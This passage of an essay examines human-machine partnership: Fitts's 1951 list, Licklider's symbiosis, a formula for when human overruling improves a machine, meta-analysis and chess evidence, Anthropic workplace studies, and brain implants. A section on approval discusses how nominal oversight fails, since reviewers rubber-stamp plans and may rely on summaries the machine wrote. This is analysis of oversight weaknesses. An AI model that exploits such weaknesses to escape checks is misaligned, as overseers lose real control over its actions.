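| Can be broken or locked up | Yes |
| Can be in only one place | Yes, but one program can control many robots |
| Wears out | Yes, but its owner can replace any part |
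| Needs supplies even when idle | No |
| Catches diseases | No, though malicious software can infect it |
| Takes decades to train | No, once another robot has the skill |
| Loses everything it knows when destroyed | No, if a backup exists |

Software in a data centre also has the first four disadvantages, because the building needs land and power and someone can bomb it. These disadvantages come from existing physically. Needing constant supplies and catching diseases come from being alive. The last two disadvantages, which contribute most to people falling behind in Hanson's scenario, come from having a mind that can't leave its hardware. A robot with Hinton's mortal hardware would share them even though it isn't alive, while an em, which has a human mind, avoids them.

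A technician who falls off a ladder at work may die. If a $30,000 robot falls instead, its owner loses up to $30,000 and can load the same program into another robot that afternoon. Employers who have to pay for scaffolding, insurance and compensation therefore have a reason to use robots for the most dangerous jobs first, even where a person would cost less per hour.

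## Partnership between humans and machines

Software is easy to copy and doesn't get tired, while a living body heals itself and can change a valve using very little energy. Because of these differences, many people hope for complementarity, where a human and a machine together do better than either alone. This is a stricter test than Ricardo's, because trade can benefit both sides even when the person does nothing to improve the machine's work.

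### Fitts's list

In a 1951 report on air-traffic control for the National Research Council, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They thought machines were better at speed, force, routine work, calculation, storing information briefly and doing several things at once. Machines are still better at all of these, but the list of human strengths has held up less well.

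| Human strength in 1951 | Example or reason given in 1951 | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint signals | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night | Not for light or sound, but still for touch in fine work |
| Recognising patterns | People know their own car when it is dusty or at a new angle | Not in ordinary photographs, but partly in unfamiliar rooms |
| Improvising | A machine tries only the solutions its designer planned | Not in software, but still in most repair work |
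| Long-term memory | People recall the relevant fact years later | Not for storage, though AI agents still lose track of things |
| Inductive reasoning | Einstein's original idea | No, because neural networks learn general patterns from examples |
| Judgement | An experienced controller can handle a new kind of emergency | Disputed |

*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) found that people no longer believed in half of these human strengths, and considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory. The strengths that clearly remain mostly involve physical surroundings, such as feeling a key catch or handling an odd-shaped part. Humans keep them for the same reasons that robots still struggle with keys and rubbish bags, so better robots would remove these advantages too.

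Fitts and his colleagues warned that they couldn't foresee what machines people would build. In 1962 Fitts wrote that making a list had been a trap. He reasoned that if psychologists understood exactly how people perform a task, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it at least as well. On this view, a list of human strengths consists partly of things nobody understands yet. Since then the list has shrunk faster than understanding has grown, because engineers can train a neural network to recognise a car without knowing how people do it.

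The report's advice about monitoring has aged better. Fitts and his colleagues thought that having a person watch an automatic system in case it failed was one of the worst ways to keep anyone alert. People with little to do get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and they can't take over sensibly if they haven't followed what was happening. The group instead recommended giving people active work and having machines stop them from making dangerous mistakes. Asking a person to approve the work of a very capable AI is close to the arrangement they advised against.

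### Licklider's interim stage

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a partnership closer than a division of tasks. He compared it to the relationship between a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive and reproduce.

In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of what he regarded as thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He therefore proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, suggest hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely situations, while computers did the clerical work in between. He gave computers only a secondary role in diagnosis, which is now one of the tasks that people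 most readily hand over to AI.

Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little important military thinking by themselves before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 years "may be 10 or 500", and expected them to be the most creative in the history of human thought. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

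He also described a less attractive arrangement, the "humanly extended machine", in which engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and keep people on to do the rest. Those people are there to help the machine more than it helps them. AI-directed labour is closer to this arrangement than to symbiosis.

### Tools as parts of the mind

The philosopher Andy Clark is more optimistic about people's ability to adapt. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), he argues that human brains are unusually good at making tools part of their thinking, and that people did this with pen and paper long before they had computers. The best-known example comes from his earlier paper with Chalmers, *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that somebody else would remember. Clark and Chalmers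 argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

If an AI system can be part of someone's mind in the same way, its abilities are partly that person's, and it makes less sense to ask which of them thinks better. But unlike Otto's notebook, an AI agent can keep working while its user is asleep. It could also work just as well for someone else. Counting it as part of a person's mind doesn't give that person control over it or the money it earns.

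Trust also makes it difficult to count an AI as part of a person's memory. One reason to count Otto's notebook as memory is that he doesn't check it against other sources. Someone who trusts an AI that completely can't catch its mistakes, but checking every answer means treating the AI as a separate adviser.

People can also improve by using a tool and still add nothing to its performance. Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professional Go players made better and more original moves after programs surpassed the human champions, but the players still couldn't beat the programs.

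### When overruling a machine helps

Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability p. A person reviews each answer and may overrule it. The person corrects a fraction c of the machine's errors but spoils a fraction s of its right answers. Together they are right with probability

p − p × s + (1 − p) × c

This is higher than p only if

c / s > p / (1 − p)

A person who reviews a machine's answers improves them only if the share of errors they correct, divided by the share of right answers they spoil, is greater than the odds that the machine is right. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, those odds are 19 to 1, so the person must correct errors at more than 19 times the rate at which they spoil right answers. In 1,000 repair plans, the machine gets 950 right and 50 wrong. A person who corrects 40 percent of the errors and spoils 2 percent of the right answers gains 20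 correct plans and loses 19. If the same person spoils 3 percent, the building's owner would do better to use the machine's plans unchanged.

If 99.9 percent of a machine's plans are correct, a person reviewing them helps only if the share of bad plans they catch is more than 999 times the share of good plans they spoil. The machine makes only ten errors in 10,000 plans, so even a person who catches all ten does more harm than good if they spoil more than ten of the other 9,990.

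To overrule a machine well, a person usually needs to know something the machine doesn't. A technician who sees water dripping from a ceiling where the plan shows no pipe has good reason to overrule even a very reliable machine. Someone looking at the same pressure readings as the machine rarely has such a reason. But the technician could also send the machine a photograph of the ceiling, and the machine could then correct the plan.

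The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they often aren't. If the technician can only pause the work for a second look, and missing an error is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the ratio needed at 99.9 percent falls from 999 to about 10. People may therefore be useful for stopping a machine long after they should no longer replace its answers with their own.

### What experiments have found

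Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the combination compared with whichever did better alone.

| Experiments | Effect of combining |
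|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Those where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Those where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64. So AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone.

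In one set of experiments, an AI detecting fake hotel reviews was right 73 percent of the time, people were right 55 percent of the time, and the two together 69 percent. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. To improve on an AI that is right 73 percent of the time, people have to correct its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoil its right answers. They must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors on the birds, while on the reviews they spoiled more answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

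Working with a superintelligence would resemble the last row of the table. But the evidence mostly concerns one kind of partnership. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that the person or the AI couldn't attempt alone. They would have excluded a repair that needs an AI's diagnosis and a person's hands, so their results are little guide to physical partnership.

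Newer studies haven't settled the matter. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring, who gave AI help to fact-checkers and radiologists and got disappointing results. Programming looks more promising. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it, much as Licklider had imagined. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This shows that expertise helps people use an AI, but the key findings don't compare these partnerships with an AI that did its own planning.

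### Human-computer chess

Chess has the longest record of partnership between humans and machines. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In 1998 he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. A month later they played a match in which both could consult a computer, and it ended 3–3. With computers to catch tactical mistakes, Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

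In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions the programs should examine and which program to trust. Chess programs still had weaknesses that a careful person could recognise, so overruling them could improve a team's play.

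Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play. The best are several hundred rating points above any human player. In correspondence chess, players may use programs and take days over a move, and nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. These draws leave people little chance to show that they add anything, but they don't prove that people add nothing, because perfect play may always lead to a draw.

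Chess is also an unusually hard test for the human partner. The board shows everything relevant, the goal never changes and playing well takes no physical skill. A technician may know that a tenant has blocked a vent with a wardrobe, but a chess player has no such local knowledge to offer. Partnerships could therefore last longer in messier work than they did in chess.

### Attention as the limit

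*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that has built its work around AI agents. By August 2026, agents in sessions that Anthropic's employees had started worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio counts agents working in parallel separately and assumes that everyone works 40 hours a week, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to 1.

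Engineers also submitted 5.1 times as many changes per person to the company's code as in December 2025. Code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code written by people. However, the company sells these agents, was studying itself, and published no raw data. It had also tripled in size within a year.

Agents spent about 80 percent of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. Infinitely fast agents would therefore shorten a session by only 20 percent, while people who responded twice as fast would shorten it by 40 percent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, and one person can run five sessions so that an agent is usually working.

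The amount of text agents produce is harder to dismiss. At Anthropic, reading a week's output from their agents would take someone in marketing 12 hours, someone in finance 43 and someone in engineering or research 424. At the 250 words a minute that Wilmers and colleagues assume, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. An engineer reading for a full 40-hour week would get through less than a tenth of it. People at Anthropic now divide their time among many agents. Licklider had the opposite problem in 1960, when computers were too fast and expensive to serve one person, so he wanted many users to share each one.

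Employees cope by managing the agents. The share of sessions spent on "meta-work", such as planning for agents and monitoring them, rose from 10 to 22 percent, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The agents are not good at judging what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who make as much fuss about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein thinks they lack a good model of what the engineer is doing, which a superintelligence would presumably have.

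Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes two possibilities: the need for humans could slow the gains from AI, or it could keep everyone employed. Both could be true for a while. As long as agents depend on people's attention, that attention is valuable, and Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical knowledge. But the long waits also give the company a strong reason to make agents less dependent on people. Its staff already use agents to sort other agents' requests and review their work. Junior staff also fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires, which could lead to the shortage of experts that Catalini and colleagues predict.

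Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles around it.

Hardly any of this work needs a body. People mostly read, plan and decide. The median Anthropic employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, but most meetings can take place by video.

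### Three possible partnerships

People could instead contribute something other than a share of the machine's thinking. The table compares three such designs.

| What the human supplies | Does it need a body? | What would make it redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and approval | No, though many goals come from bodily needs | As a check on errors, a machine more reliable than its reviewer. As consent, no technical advance |
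| Physical action and local observation | Yes, but a robot body could do | Cheap sensors, adapted buildings and capable robots |
| A brain linked to the machine by an implant | Yes, a living brain and whatever keeps it alive | A machine that does better without the brain |

#### Goals and approval

Human approval can be a way to catch a machine's errors, which stops being useful once the machine is reliable enough. It can also be a form of consent. A patient may refuse an operation without knowing more about surgery than the surgeon. A tenant who wants a cool bedroom isn't making a mistake that a better heating system could correct. The wishes would still be the tenant's even if a machine could predict them so well that nobody needed to ask.

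Consent is the human contribution least threatened by better machines. It gives people a moral claim, and bargaining power where the law enforces it, but it doesn't make them productive. People could lose that bargaining power if whoever controls the machines stops asking for their consent.

People could also keep control in name only. Someone who has to approve hundreds of plans a day will soon approve them without reading, and the machine may have written the summaries they rely on. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that anyone has effective control. The evidence they found that agents can take more kinds of action is stronger than the evidence that anyone can reliably check those actions or recover from failures. They propose letting agents do more only where there is evidence that people can limit the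 agents' authority, detect failures and recover safely. People would then make fewer, larger decisions, such as how much an agent may spend or which valves it may close, which is more realistic than approving every step.

#### Physical action and local observation

A person who senses and handles things for a machine avoids most of the problems with overruling it, because the two aren't competing to make the same decision. The person can report that a pipe is damp or that a room smells of burning, and then do something about it.

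Machines may take over monitoring long before they take over repairs. A leak sensor costs little and works continuously. But it detects only what someone thought to look for, while a person may notice something nobody expected. Licklider thought this mattered because, although each such event is unlikely, the chance that one of them will happen is often too large to ignore. A camera connected to a good enough AI could eventually detect many of these events too.

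Owners can also change buildings so that they need less physical work. Zhu and Cai mention that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common standard through which agents could find and operate programmable devices. In a building with motorised valves, an agent could shut off the water without a technician or a robot. Someone would still have to install the valves and replace them when they broke, but people could lose much of the routine work before any robot matched human dexterity.

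#### Brain implants

Licklider hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", but he was thinking of better displays, programming languages and shared computers. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has proposed a much closer connection, partly so that people can keep up with AI.

So far, implants have mainly helped people with paralysis. Willett and colleagues reported in 2023 that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, though about one word in four was wrong. In 2024, Card and colleagues reported about 97 percent accuracy for another patient. These are great gains for the patients, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would still communicate faster by talking.

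A faster connection might not help much. Olin-Ammentorp's limit of ten bits a second applies to more than speech, so much of the bottleneck is probably in the brain rather than in the mouth or fingers. Even if an implant let Anthropic's engineers absorb text ten times faster, reading their agents' output would still take 42 hours a week, and they would also have to understand it at that speed.

An implant doesn't solve the problem of knowing when to overrule the machine, either. It could deliver the machine's answers instantly without making the person any better at recognising the wrong ones. If the machine did better alone, the brain would only slow it down or make its work worse. The person might still want the implant to learn faster or recover lost speech, but those benefits give the machine no reason to keep the partnership.

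A person with a brain implant would also take on new risks. Surgery can cause infection, and replacing an old implant is much harder than replacing a phone. If the implant relied on a company's computers, that company could raise its prices, change the software or end the service. Someone who depended on the implant for everyday thinking would find it very hard to refuse the company's terms.
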